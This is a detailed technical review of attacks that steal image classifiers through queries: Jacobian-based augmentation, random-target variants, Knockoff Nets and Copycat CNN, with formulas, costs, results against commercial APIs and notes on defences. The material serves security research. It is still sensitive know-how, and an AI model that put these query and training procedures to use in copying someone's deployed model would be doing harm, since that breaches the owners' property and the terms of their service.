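These comparisons are between attacks of very different sizes. By the formulas above, nine rounds take 51,200 queries without the reservoir and 3,200 with it. Matching the plain version with a sixteenth of the queries is useful, but the plain version might have done nearly as well if stopped early. The plain version reaches 3,200 images after five rounds, and in the MetaMind attack its accuracy had levelled off by then. Logistic-regression substitutes levelled off even sooner, after 800 or 1,600 queries depending on the version of the paper. A fairer test of the reservoir would compare attacks with and without it at the same number of queries.

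The smaller differences in the table may also be noise, because each figure seems to come from a single run. The logistic-regression copy of the decision tree, for example, improved by almost 8 points when the reservoir removed most of its queries.

Papernot and colleagues also tried support-vector machines as substitutes, with a different formula for altering the images. Neither the alternating step nor reservoir sampling helped these substitutes, which agreed with a support-vector victim on 79.80% of test images but with the neural network and logistic regression victims on only about 12%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

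### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues then attacked two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and Google Cloud Prediction. They uploaded the MNIST training set to each and received classifiers with about 92% accuracy. Their attack started from 100 seeds and used only the labels the services returned. To measure transferability, they altered the 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3.

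| Version | Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 rounds | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Plain, 6 rounds | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| Both refinements, 6 rounds | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

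The paper's abstract introduces reservoir sampling and then reports transferability of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google after 800 queries. Both results come from the plain version with a logistic-regression substitute. The alternating step and reservoir sampling would make no difference at 800 queries with the settings from the agreement experiments, which fit the 2,000 queries in the last row, because neither takes effect before the fourth round.

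In the longer attacks, the refinements had mixed effects. Against Amazon, they cut the neural-network substitute's queries by more than two thirds and lowered its transferability by about one point. The logistic-regression substitute did slightly better with 800 queries without the refinements than with 2,000 queries with them. Against Google, they lowered transferability by 5.6 points for the neural-network substitute and raised it by 5.7 points for logistic regression.

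Amazon's documentation later showed that its classifier was also a logistic regression. In a separate experiment by Papernot and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred from one logistic regression to another more than 94% of the time. The attack on Amazon therefore probably succeeded more because of the type of model than because of the choice of queries.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to defend the Google classifier by adding adversarial examples to its training data. With a new substitute and plain JBDA, 94.2% of adversarial examples fooled the retrained classifier after three rounds, and all did after six. But this was a crude version of the defence, because Google's service did not let them generate fresh adversarial examples at every training step. When they did so on their own neural network with changes of ε = 0.3, only 1.31% of the substitute's adversarial examples of that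 size succeeded. When they trained with smaller changes of ε = 0.15, 38.54% succeeded.

### Better training and random targets

Juuti and colleagues kept JBDA's basic idea of growing queries from seeds, but changed how the attacker trains the substitute and alters the images.

The attacker uses the cross-validated training that had already done well on seeds alone. The attacker tries 30 combinations of settings, tests each on one fifth of the labelled seeds at a time, and keeps the best for the rest of the attack. On MNIST, this lengthened the whole attack from 4.5 minutes to 26, which is still practical.

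To make a query, the attacker picks a random class other than the one the victim gave and moves the image towards it. Copies of the same image can therefore move in different directions, so they overlap less than in plain JBDA. With only two classes, the target is always the other class, so the step is the same as the negative phase of the alternating version. Juuti and colleagues also quadruple the set each round, so 100 seeds become 102,400 images after five rounds instead of ten. In the strongest version, the attacker takes several smaller steps instead of one and recalculates the gradient at each, so some pixels can move further than others.

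Later work on defences still tests them against random-target attacks. *RADEP* (2025) uses three attacks, including an enhanced JBDA called JBDA-TR. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) also describes the random-target method, but its printed formula moves the image away from the target, because it subtracts the sign of the derivatives of the target class's probability. Juuti and colleagues move the image towards the target by subtracting the gradient of the target's loss.

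They also tested a method that ignores the substitute and randomly changes the brightness of each colour channel. The next table compares the ways of making queries. All of them used the improved training, ten seeds per class, label-only output and 100,000 to 111,000 queries.

| How the attacker alters images | MNIST agreement | MNIST targeted transferability | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB targeted transferability |
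|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the current class | 96.0% | 28.3% | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| One step towards a random class | 96.8% | 32.9% | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Several small steps towards a random class | 96.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Random colour changes | 88.9% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 9.5% |

Random targets helped a little on digits. On traffic signs, they helped only when the attacker also split the step, and a single step towards a random class lowered agreement by more than 13 points. Random colour changes gave the best agreement on traffic signs but by far the worst transferability. Juuti and colleagues think the colour changes raised agreement because the attacker's photographs sometimes differed greatly in contrast, and the changes made the set more like the victim's training images. The attacker learns little from such queries about how the victim responds to changes in single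 pixels, which may be why the adversarial examples transferred poorly.

For the final comparison with the original JBDA, they used random targets with a larger total step of 64/255, about a quarter of the brightness range, and kept the smaller step of 25.5/255 for the colour changes.

| Attack | MNIST agreement | MNIST targeted transferability | GTSRB agreement | GTSRB targeted transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
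| Original JBDA | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Random targets, larger step | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour changes | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

For adversarial examples that only have to cause a misclassification, transferability on MNIST rose from 56.2% to 87.7%. The largest gains that Juuti and colleagues report for traffic signs are 46 points in agreement and 44 points in targeted transferability, but these gains come from different attacks. An attacker who wanted both would have to use random targets and accept an agreement gain of about 31 points.

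Much of the improvement in agreement came from better training. On traffic signs, the improved training with 430 seeds and no synthetic queries gave 32.0% agreement, nearly twice what the original JBDA reached with about 110,000 synthetic queries. Adding plain synthetic queries raised agreement to 39.6%, and using random targets with small steps raised it to 50.8%. Synthetic queries mattered more for targeted transferability, which rose from 16.9% with seeds alone to 59.3% with plain synthetic queries and 76.3% with random targets.

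The original JBDA in this comparison is also weaker than the best version Papernot and colleagues had described. Juuti and colleagues use the loss-gradient formula in every round and do not mention the alternating step. The gains over an alternating version might be smaller.

Juuti and colleagues also tested how much the attacker gains from probability vectors. With 50 seeds per class and no synthetic queries, probabilities improved agreement by at most three points over labels alone. But on MNIST they raised ordinary transferability from 48% to 65%. Returning only labels would therefore do little to stop an attacker from copying what the classifier does, but could make adversarial examples harder to produce.

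In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, an assumption Papernot and colleagues did not make. To see how much this helps, Juuti and colleagues built MNIST networks with one to five layers and tried each as a substitute for every other. Agreement fell mainly when the substitute was simpler than the victim. Transferability fell in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, often by more than half, so an attacker who must guess the architecture should probably expect less than the 87.7% reached with random targets on MNIST.

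## How does Knockoff Nets choose its queries?

With Knockoff Nets, the attacker only has to choose which existing photographs to send, without making any new images. Orekondy and colleagues released the method on 6 December 2018 and presented it in 2019 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

Unlike JBDA, Knockoff Nets needs no images from the victim's own task, but its standard form relies on the victim's full probability vectors and a network already trained on ImageNet.

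*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a separate study of the attack, describes this attacker as weaker than those in earlier work. The attacker does know less at the start, but each answer gives them more information, and the pretrained network can recognise shapes and textures before the attack begins.

### The procedure

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a query pool, such as ImageNet.
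2. They pick images from the pool, either at random or with a rule that adapts to the victim's answers.
3. They send these images to the victim and store each one with the probability vector it returns.
4. They take a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on the transfer set, which means that they continue its training on the new data.

The attacker can count the victim's classes from the length of the probability vector. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, so Orekondy and colleagues suggest using a reasonably large standard network, such as a VGG or a ResNet, for the knockoff.

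In step 4, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy between the two models' answers. If the victim gives class k the probability y_k and the substitute gives it ŷ_k, the loss for one image is

L(y, ŷ) = −Σ y_k · ln ŷ_k,

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the victim answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A substitute that returns the same vector has a loss of 0.80, the lowest possible for this image. A substitute that returns (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) picks the same class but has a loss of 0.97, because it is too confident. If the attacker had only the victim's label, the order would be reversed: the loss would be 0.36 for the first substitute and 0.11 for the second.

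The attacker trains the substitute twice. While querying, they update it after every four images with a small learning rate. After using up the query budget, they retrain it on the whole transfer set for 100 passes. All the accuracy figures that Orekondy and colleagues report come from this second training.

### The query pools

Orekondy and colleagues compared three pools of images. The first is ImageNet. For the second, they drew 2,000 photographs from each OpenImages category and removed duplicates.

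The third pool, D² (a "dataset of datasets"), combines the first two pools with the training images of all four victims, which classify everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and retinal scans. It contains 2.2 million images with 2,129 different labels.

An attack with D² is closed-world because the pool deliberately includes the victim's training images. An attack with ImageNet or OpenImages is open-world because the pool contains images of the victim's classes only by coincidence. The open-world setting is much closer to a real attack, since companies rarely publish their training data. The closed-world setting is still useful for testing whether a query-selection rule picks the relevant images when they are certain to be in the pool.

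Even in the closed world, relevant images are rare. The bird classifier's roughly 6,000 training images make up 0.3% of D². For comparison, Orekondy and colleagues also queried each victim with only its own training images, which amounts to ordinary distillation without the correct labels.

### The random strategy

In the random strategy, the attacker draws images from the pool with equal probability and never sends the same image twice. They need no labels for the pool and can choose all the queries before the attack starts.

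Many randomly chosen queries may have little to do with the victim's task. Orekondy and colleagues give the example of sending too many pictures of dogs to a bird classifier. An attacker who sends 60,000 queries drawn at random from D² would find only about 160 of the bird classifier's training images.

The victim's answers to images outside its classes can look absurd. One victim labeled an ImageNet photograph "tomato" with probability 0.96, and the bird classifier labeled another "cactus wren" with probability 0.95, although ImageNet's 1,000 classes include neither. Orekondy and colleagues found no sensible connection between image and answer in such cases. Substitutes trained on these answers still classified real test images well, including images from classes that ImageNet lacks.

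### The adaptive strategy

The adaptive strategy uses the victim's answers to decide what to send next. It chooses a label, such as "sparrow" or "sofa", and then draws images with that label from the pool. These labels come with the public dataset and need not match the victim's classes.

The labels form a tree, with broad groups near the root and specific labels at the ends of the branches. OpenImages comes with its own hierarchy. For ImageNet, Orekondy and colleagues used a pretrained network to describe the average image of each class with 2,048 numbers and merged similar classes into 30 groups. For D², the branches are the datasets the images came from.

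The strategy needs labelled images, which limits where an attacker can use it. When Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial face-analysis service, they had to draw images at random because their photographs of faces had no useful labels. They suggest that an attacker could group unlabelled images by similarity instead, but did not test this.

The attacker uses a bandit algorithm to learn which labels are worth drawing images from. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler who must find the best machines while playing, without knowing their payouts in advance. McGill University's *Multi-arm Bandits Part 2* defines the general problem as repeatedly choosing among k actions, each with an immediate reward, to maximise the total reward. In Knockoff Nets, the actions are the labels, and the reward measures how useful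 the victim's answers seem to be.

The rewards in Knockoff Nets change during the attack, partly because good images run out, whereas in the textbook bandit problem each action's rewards always follow the same distribution. Against the bird classifier in the closed world, the algorithm chose images from the victim's training data for roughly the first 2,000 steps, then moved on to related labels such as "ostrich" and "jaguar".

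### How the preferences change

Each label z has a preference H(z), a number that starts at a set value and changes with the rewards. The algorithm turns preferences into probabilities with a softmax:

π(z) = e^H(z) / Σ e^H(z′),

where the sum runs over z and its siblings, the other nodes that share its parent in the tree. A higher preference means a higher probability, but every label keeps some chance of selection.

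Suppose the algorithm draws label z and receives the reward r. Let r̄ be the average reward over a fixed number of recent steps, and let α be the step size. The preferences then change as follows:

- for the chosen label, H(z) increases by α·(r − r̄)·(1 − π(z));
- for each sibling z′, H(z′) decreases by α·(r − r̄)·π(z′).

If the reward is below average, r − r̄ is negative and both changes reverse. The step size is 1/N(z), where N(z) is how many times the algorithm has drawn label z, so the first draws have the largest effect.

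Orekondy and colleagues print these formulas with errors. The 2018 version leaves out the exponential in the softmax's denominator, which the CVPR version restores. Both versions have a plus sign where the update to the siblings' preferences needs a minus sign. The formulas above follow the standard algorithm, which McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) derives in full.

Take three sibling labels with preferences of 0, so that each has a probability of 0.333. The algorithm draws the first label and gets a reward of 0.9, compared with a recent average of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the preferences and probabilities become:

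| Label | Change in preference | New preference | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | +0.4 × 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.427 |
| Second | −0.4 × 0.333 | −0.133 | 0.286 |
| Third | −0.4 × 0.333 | −0.133 | 0.286 |

A reward of 0.1 would instead have lowered the chosen label's probability to 0.251.

The printed plus sign is probably a misprint. With it, the chosen label would rise only to 0.364. If there were only two siblings, the plus sign would raise both preferences by the same amount, and the algorithm could never learn which label was better.

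### What the tree adds

To choose a label, the algorithm starts at the root and draws one branch at each level until it reaches a leaf. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. After receiving the reward, the algorithm updates the preferences at every level of the chosen path.

A good result for one label therefore makes related labels more likely to be drawn too. For example, a pool might have 60 bird labels on one branch and 20 furniture labels on another. The algorithm starts with every label equally likely, at 1.25%, so the bird branch has a probability of 75%. It draws "sparrow" and receives the same reward as before, 0.4 above average. The next table compares the result with that of a flat bandit, which treats the 80 labels as a single list.

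| Label | Before | After, with the tree | After, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1.25% | 1.94% | 1.85% |
| Each other bird | 1.25% | 1.30% | 1.24% |
| Each piece of furniture | 1.25% | 1.07% | 1.24% |

With the tree, one good answer about a sparrow raises the probability of querying all the other birds. The flat bandit lowers the probability for those birds and for furniture alike, so it has to try each bird separately. This matters with 2,129 labels, because a budget of 60,000 queries allows only 15,000 steps of four images, or about seven steps per label. When Orekondy and colleagues compared the two versions with D², the flat bandit needed twice as many queries to reach 50% accuracy on birds.

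The learned probabilities also hint at the victim's purpose. Against the bird classifier, with ImageNet as the pool, the most likely labels included goldfinch, house finch and indigo bunting, as well as animals that are not birds, such as vine snake and jaguar. An attacker who didn't know the purpose could guess from this list that it had something to do with birds.

### The three rewards

The attacker has no test images from the victim's task, so they cannot measure how much a query improves the substitute's accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues instead base the reward on three measures that the attacker can compute during the attack.

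**Certainty** is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities:

R_cert = y_first − y_second.

An answer of 0.90 for one class and 0.07 for the next earns 0.83. An answer of 0.40 and 0.35 earns only 0.05.

**Diversity** is higher when the victim's answer differs from its recent answers:

R_div = Σ max(0, y_k − ȳ_k),

where ȳ_k is the recent average probability of class k. Suppose the recent answers average (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). Another confident answer for the first class, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), earns 0.10, while a confident answer for the second class, (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), earns 0.80. Without this reward, the algorithm might keep drawing images of a single class that the victim recognises easily. (This is the CVPR formula. The 2018 version compares two averages from different times.)

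**Loss** is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the substitute's current prediction:

R_loss = L(y, ŷ).

The loss reward favours images on which the substitute's predictions don't yet match the victim's. Only this reward depends on the substitute, so an attacker who used only the certainty and diversity rewards could choose every query without training a substitute.

The loss reward can favour images that the certainty reward discourages, because cross-entropy is higher when the victim is less certain, even when the two models' outputs match. If both models output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the loss is 0.11. If both give all three classes a probability of one third, the loss is 1.10, although the substitute has nothing left to learn from that image.

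When the attacker uses several rewards, they rescale each to between 0 and 1, subtract its recent average and add up the results. Orekondy and colleagues used certainty alone in the closed world and all three rewards in the open world, because these choices had worked best in their tests. A real attacker could not make this comparison without images from the victim's task.

Later work has not always used these combinations. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes both strategies and uses the random one by default. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* uses the toolbox's adaptive version with a loss-based reward. Orekondy and colleagues tested the loss reward only together with the other two, so their results do not show how well it works alone.

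### Why reward confident answers?

Active learning usually favours examples the model is unsure how to classify. If every image in the pool shows a bird, an image that could be either of two species helps the model tell them apart, while an obvious sparrow adds little.

Most of the images in an attacker's pool may have nothing to do with the victim's task. When a bird classifier gives an uncertain answer about a photograph, the photograph most likely shows something unrelated, such as a car or a kitchen. A confident answer suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data. In the closed world, rewarding certainty worked best, while rewarding uncertainty did worse because it led the algorithm to irrelevant images. In the open world, the choice of reward made little difference.

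This result does not rule out the usual active learning approach of choosing images that the *learner* is unsure about. The certainty reward measures the *victim's* confidence, and the uncertainty reward in the comparison seems to be the same measure reversed. An attacker can look for images that the victim is sure about but the substitute is not, and combining the certainty and loss rewards does roughly this.

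Confidence is also an unreliable sign of relevance, as the answers "tomato" and "cactus wren" show. The retinal scan classifier gave confident answers to every kind of image, so its confidence scores did not help the algorithm tell good queries from bad ones. The adaptive strategy gained little or nothing against this victim.

### Copycat CNN

Six months before Knockoff Nets, *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) also copied image classifiers using ordinary photographs. The attacker sends the victim the whole collection of images, without selecting among them. The collection contained 3,420,662 images, almost all from ImageNet and the rest from COCO, another public set of photographs. The attacker discards any labels that came with the images and uses only the victim's labels.

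They fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 network as the substitute, making at most five passes over the data. They tested the attack on three tasks: recognizing seven facial expressions, classifying nine kinds of object, and detecting pedestrian crossings in satellite images. For comparison, they trained networks on a smaller set of images from the same task, once with the correct labels and once with the victim's labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes.

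| Network | Facial expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Task images, correct labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Task images, victim's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Public photographs, victim's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Public photographs, then task images, victim's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

Substitutes trained only on public photographs reached 0.94× to 0.99× the victim's accuracy. On all three tasks, they did better than a network trained on real task images with correct labels. Training on the victim's labels also worked better than training on the correct labels for the same images, most clearly on objects, where accuracy was almost eight points higher. Correia-Silva and colleagues conclude that copying the victim's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having a small set of correct labels.

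The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The substitute had the same architecture as the victim, and no task had more than nine classes. In the facial expression task, both networks started from one already trained to recognise faces. The public photographs were also partly related to the object task, since ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles. Correia-Silva and colleagues call for tests with hundreds or thousands of classes. *Knockoff Nets* partly provides these, with victims that have up to 256 classes.

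Correia-Silva and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. Labelling all the public photographs cost $342 and took almost four days. The substitute reached 34.1% accuracy on their test faces, compared with 35.1% for the service, a relative accuracy of 0.97×. This is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because two classifiers that are wrong about two thirds of the time could easily be wrong about different faces, and they do not report how often the two gave the same label.

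More suitable images would have saved most of the money. A substitute trained on 65,660 images of faces, which cost less than seven dollars to label, reached 35.4%. Fine-tuning the first substitute on these faces gave 34.8%, so the 3.4 million other photographs did not help here.

Correia-Silva and colleagues tried one form of selection in an early experiment. They discarded images until the classes in the substitute's training data had the same proportions as in the victim's. This removed more than 40% of the images and did not improve the copy, perhaps because the smaller set captured less of the victim's behaviour. They selected the images after the victim had labelled all of them, so the selection could not have reduced the number of queries.

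## How close do Knockoff Nets copies come to their victims?

Orekondy and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets on four victims, each a ResNet-34 (a standard 34-layer image-recognition network) pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for one task. In the main experiments, the substitute was also a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows test accuracy when the attacker draws images at random, with relative accuracy in brackets. The attacker was allowed 60,000 queries, except when using the victim's own training images, which numbered between about 6,000 (birds) and 34,100 (retinal scans).

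| Task | Victim | Copy from the victim's training images | Copy from D² | Copy from ImageNet | Copy from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05×) | 76.6% (0.97×) | 75.4% (0.96×) | 73.6% (0.93×) |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92×) | 68.3% (0.89×) | 68.0% (0.89×) | 65.6% (0.86×) |
| Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99×) | 68.3% (0.91×) | 66.5% (0.89×) | 69.9% (0.93×) |
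| Retinal scans (Diabetic5) | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93×) | 48.9% (0.84×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 47.0% (0.81×) |

Substitutes trained with random ImageNet photographs reached 0.82× to 0.96× the victim's accuracy. Using OpenImages instead changed relative accuracy by at most 0.04×. D², a large pool that includes the victim's training images, did only slightly better than ImageNet because a random draw from it contains few of those images.

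An attacker who has the victim's own training images can make a better copy with far fewer queries. For indoor scenes, 14,300 of these images gave 74.4% accuracy, while 60,000 ImageNet photographs gave 66.5%. The gap was smallest for birds, at 2.3 points, partly because the victim's own images did not produce a very good copy either. This may be because Orekondy and colleagues trained the victims on randomly cropped and mirrored images, but trained the substitutes on a single central crop of each image. With only about 30 training images per species, the victim probably gained a lot from the extra variety.

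The substitute trained on Caltech256's own images was 3.8 points more accurate than its victim. Orekondy and colleagues think this is because training on probabilities reduces overfitting. The extra accuracy is useful to a thief, but it also means the substitute isn't a perfect imitation, since the two models must disagree on at least 3.8% of the test images.

Orekondy and colleagues showed that the copies do their victims' job well, but they didn't measure how often a copy gives the same answer as its victim. Based on the accuracies alone, the ImageNet copy of the Caltech256 victim could agree with it on anywhere from 54% to 97% of the test images.

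Relative accuracy also makes the retinal-scan copies look better than they are. Their test set has 200 images for each of five grades, so guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that 20% leaves 38.1 points for the victim and 27.7 for the ImageNet copy, which lowers the ratio from 0.82 to 0.73. For the other three victims, guessing scores 1.5% or less, so subtracting it makes almost no difference.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested different substitute architectures on Caltech256, against ResNet-34 and VGG-16 victims. AlexNet, an older and simpler network, made the worst copies, and the much larger ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 made the best. ResNet-34 and VGG-16 copied each other about equally well. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can therefore pick a large network, at least when both models start from ImageNet pretraining.

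### Does the adaptive strategy help?

The next table shows how many percentage points the adaptive strategy gained or lost compared with random queries, again after 60,000 queries.

| Query pool | Everyday objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D² | +6.1 | +6.4 | +8.0 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet | +0.8 | +1.7 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| OpenImages | +0.6 | +4.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

The adaptive strategy works very well with D², which contains the victim's training images. On birds, it needed 10,000 queries to reach the 68.3% accuracy that random queries reached with 60,000. For three of the four victims, the final copies were at least as accurate as copies trained only on the victim's own images, probably because the algorithm kept sending related photographs after it had used up those images.

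A real attacker would have to use something like ImageNet or OpenImages, and should expect a much smaller gain from the adaptive strategy. The largest gain was 4.5 points, on birds with OpenImages, where the strategy reached 57% accuracy with about two thirds of the queries. Most of the other gains were below two points.

Orekondy and colleagues report that the adaptive strategy lowered accuracy on retinal scans, from 47.7% to 44.6% with ImageNet and from 48.9% to 48.3% with D². They nevertheless write that it improved accuracy "consistently" across all the victims, by up to 4.5%. The 4.5% seems to refer only to the open world, since the gains with D² were larger.

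However, the drop with ImageNet is not strong evidence that the adaptive strategy does harm, because an accuracy of around 47% on 1,000 test images is uncertain by about plus or minus three points. Orekondy and colleagues also report only one figure per setting, without repeated runs, so gains of less than a point mean little too. The comparison slightly favours the adaptive strategy, because they used the rewards that had performed best in their tests, while the random strategy has nothing to tune.

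The comparison of the rewards covered budgets of up to 20,000 queries. With D², adding the diversity and loss rewards to the certainty reward made the copies slightly worse, because these two rewards favor unfamiliar images, which wastes queries when the pool already contains the ideal images. With ImageNet, the largest improvement over random queries came from using all three rewards on the bird classifier.

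The adaptive strategy may not need all of the victim's training images. When Orekondy and colleagues reduced the overlap between D² and the victim's training images to a tenth, accuracy on Caltech256 fell by at most three points. But they do not make clear whether they also shrank the rest of the pool. If they did, the victim's images were as common in it as before, and the algorithm's task was no harder. When they reduced the overlap in labels instead, the certainty reward alone did worse against some victims, and using all three rewards restored the accuracy.

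The adaptive strategy helps mainly by finding relevant images in a pool full of irrelevant ones. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* uses it with queries from the victim's own dataset. Of that data, 60% trains the victim, 20% serves as the attacker's queries and 20% is for testing. Every query is therefore relevant to the task, so the strategy can help much less.

### Copying a commercial service

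Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a commercial face-analysis service, which returns attributes with a confidence score for each face in a picture. They don't name the service or the attributes.

This attacker knew more than the one in the main experiments. The researchers knew what the service's answers meant, and they sent only pictures of faces because the service returns nothing useful for other images. They drew queries at random from two pools: CelebA, a public set of 220,000 celebrity photographs, and 98,000 faces they cropped from OpenImages.

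The substitutes reached 0.76× to 0.82× the service's accuracy. The OpenImages faces worked better, giving 0.82× on both test sets. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of those images. A ResNet-101 did no better than the smaller ResNet-34.

Knockoff Nets puts the cost of the attack at $30. It quotes prices of one to two dollars per 1,000 queries, so $30 buys 15,000 to 30,000 queries. Its results extend to 30,000 queries, so the $30 figure seems to assume the lower price. At the higher price, the same attack would cost $60. Either way, the attack is very cheap compared with collecting and labelling a training set.

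The accuracy figures call for some caution because the researchers had no independent test set. They sent about 5,000 images to the service and used its answers, after manual screening, as the correct labels. The test therefore measures agreement with the service more than accuracy on the task. Screening may also have removed images with wrong or unclear answers, and the service's behavior on those images might have been the hardest to copy.

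It is also hard to judge 0.82× without knowing the attributes. If an attribute has two equally common values, guessing gets half the answers right, so a copy that gets around 80% right is useful but not very close. The same score would be impressive for an attribute with dozens of values.

### Reproducing the attack

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the random attack on five ResNet-34 victims that they had trained. Three victims had the same tasks as in the original experiments (classifying everyday objects, birds and retinal scans), and the other two classified GTSRB traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images. They sent each victim 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class, compared with 60,000 in the original experiments.

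In the paper's final version (2020), the substitutes reached 0.75 to 0.97 times the victim's accuracy. The traffic-sign copy had 94.8% accuracy against the victim's 98.1%, and the CIFAR-10 copy had 88.2% against 94.6%. These results broadly confirm the original ones, although they used a larger budget.

An earlier draft had been less favourable to the attack:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy in the draft | Relative accuracy |
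|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 0.92× |
| CUBS200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 0.71× |
| Diabetic5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 0.83× |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 92.4% | 0.94× |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 0.75× |

The training settings probably explain most of the difference between the two versions. In the draft, Atli and colleagues trained the substitutes for 200 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.1. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network's weights.) Orekondy and colleagues had used these settings for most of their victims, but trained their substitutes for 100 passes at a rate of 0.01. Atli and colleagues switched to those substitute settings for the final version, and the CIFAR-10 copy improved by 17 points. A high learning rate can overwrite much of what a pretrained network has learned, which would reduce accuracy most when the new training images have little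 to do with the task.

An attacker could therefore lose far more from poor training than they could gain from the adaptive strategy, which improved open-world results by at most 4.5 points.

The exception is the copy of the retinal-scan classifier, which has the lowest relative accuracy of the five in the final version, 0.75×, compared with 0.83× in the draft and 0.82× in *Knockoff Nets*. But the two teams had copied quite different victims. Orekondy and colleagues trained theirs on 34,100 scans, gave more weight to the rare grades, and got 58.1% accuracy on 1,000 test images. Atli and colleagues expanded the dataset to correct the imbalance between grades, trained on 85,108 images, and got 71.1% on 21,278 test images. The two victims label the same photographs differently, so the copies also learned from different labels.

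Even the original team's figures vary for this task. Orekondy and colleagues later released models trained with a revised version of their code, and warn that results may differ slightly from the paper. With 60,000 random ImageNet queries, the released copies have the following accuracies:

| Task | Victim | Substitute | Relative accuracy | Relative accuracy in *Knockoff Nets* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
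| Everyday objects | 78.4% | 76.0% | 0.97× | 0.96× |
| Birds | 77.1% | 67.7% | 0.88× | 0.89× |
| Indoor scenes | 76.0% | 68.2% | 0.90× | 0.89× |
| Retinal scans | 59.4% | 43.6% | 0.73× | 0.82× |

The first three results match the paper closely, but the copy of the retinal-scan classifier is clearly worse. The release notes give no accuracies for the adaptive copies, and Atli and colleagues tested only random queries, so neither set of results confirms the adaptive strategy's gains.

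Average accuracy can also hide classes on which the copy does poorly. Against the CIFAR-10 victim, the copy in the final version of Atli and colleagues' paper had 95% accuracy on automobiles, two points below the victim, but 79% on horses, compared with the victim's 96%. The victim had rarely labeled the ImageNet photographs "horse" or "deer", so the copy had few examples of either. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add more images for such classes, or remove some of the images that the victim classified less confidently.

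### When the victim returns less information

The attacks so far used full probability vectors. Orekondy and colleagues used Caltech256 and random ImageNet queries to test whether an owner could stop them by returning less information. The table shows the substitute's accuracy as a share of what the attacker achieved with the full vector.

| What the victim returns | Share of full-output accuracy |
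|---|---|
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99× |
| The five highest probabilities | 0.96× |
| The two highest probabilities | 0.91× |
| Only the label | 0.76–0.84× |

Rounding hardly protects the victim. Returning only the label protects it more, but the copy is still useful. If the same drop in accuracy applied to the 75.4% copy in the main experiment, that copy would fall to between 57% and 63%, or 0.73 to 0.80 times the victim's accuracy.

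An attacker learns much less from an unrelated photograph when the victim returns only its top label instead of the full probability vector. The bird classifier, for example, gave one ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.14 for gadwall (a duck), 0.13 for chuck-will's-widow (a nightjar) and 0.10 for Swainson's warbler. If the attacker sees only the label, the substitute is trained to give gadwall a probability of 1, and the similar probabilities for the other species are lost.

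Atli and colleagues found a much larger loss for some victims. The last column of the next table is the label-only accuracy divided by the accuracy with full probabilities, so it is comparable with the figures above.

| Victim | Classes | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with labels only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61× |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33× |
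| GTSRB | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75× |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92× |

These figures appear in the final version of the paper, but the accuracies for copies trained on probabilities differ from its main results. The CIFAR-10 copy, for instance, has 71.1% accuracy here and 88.2% in the main results. All five of these accuracies match the draft's exactly, so Atli and colleagues seem to have kept this comparison from the draft without repeating it at the lower learning rate. The label-only copies probably used the older settings too.

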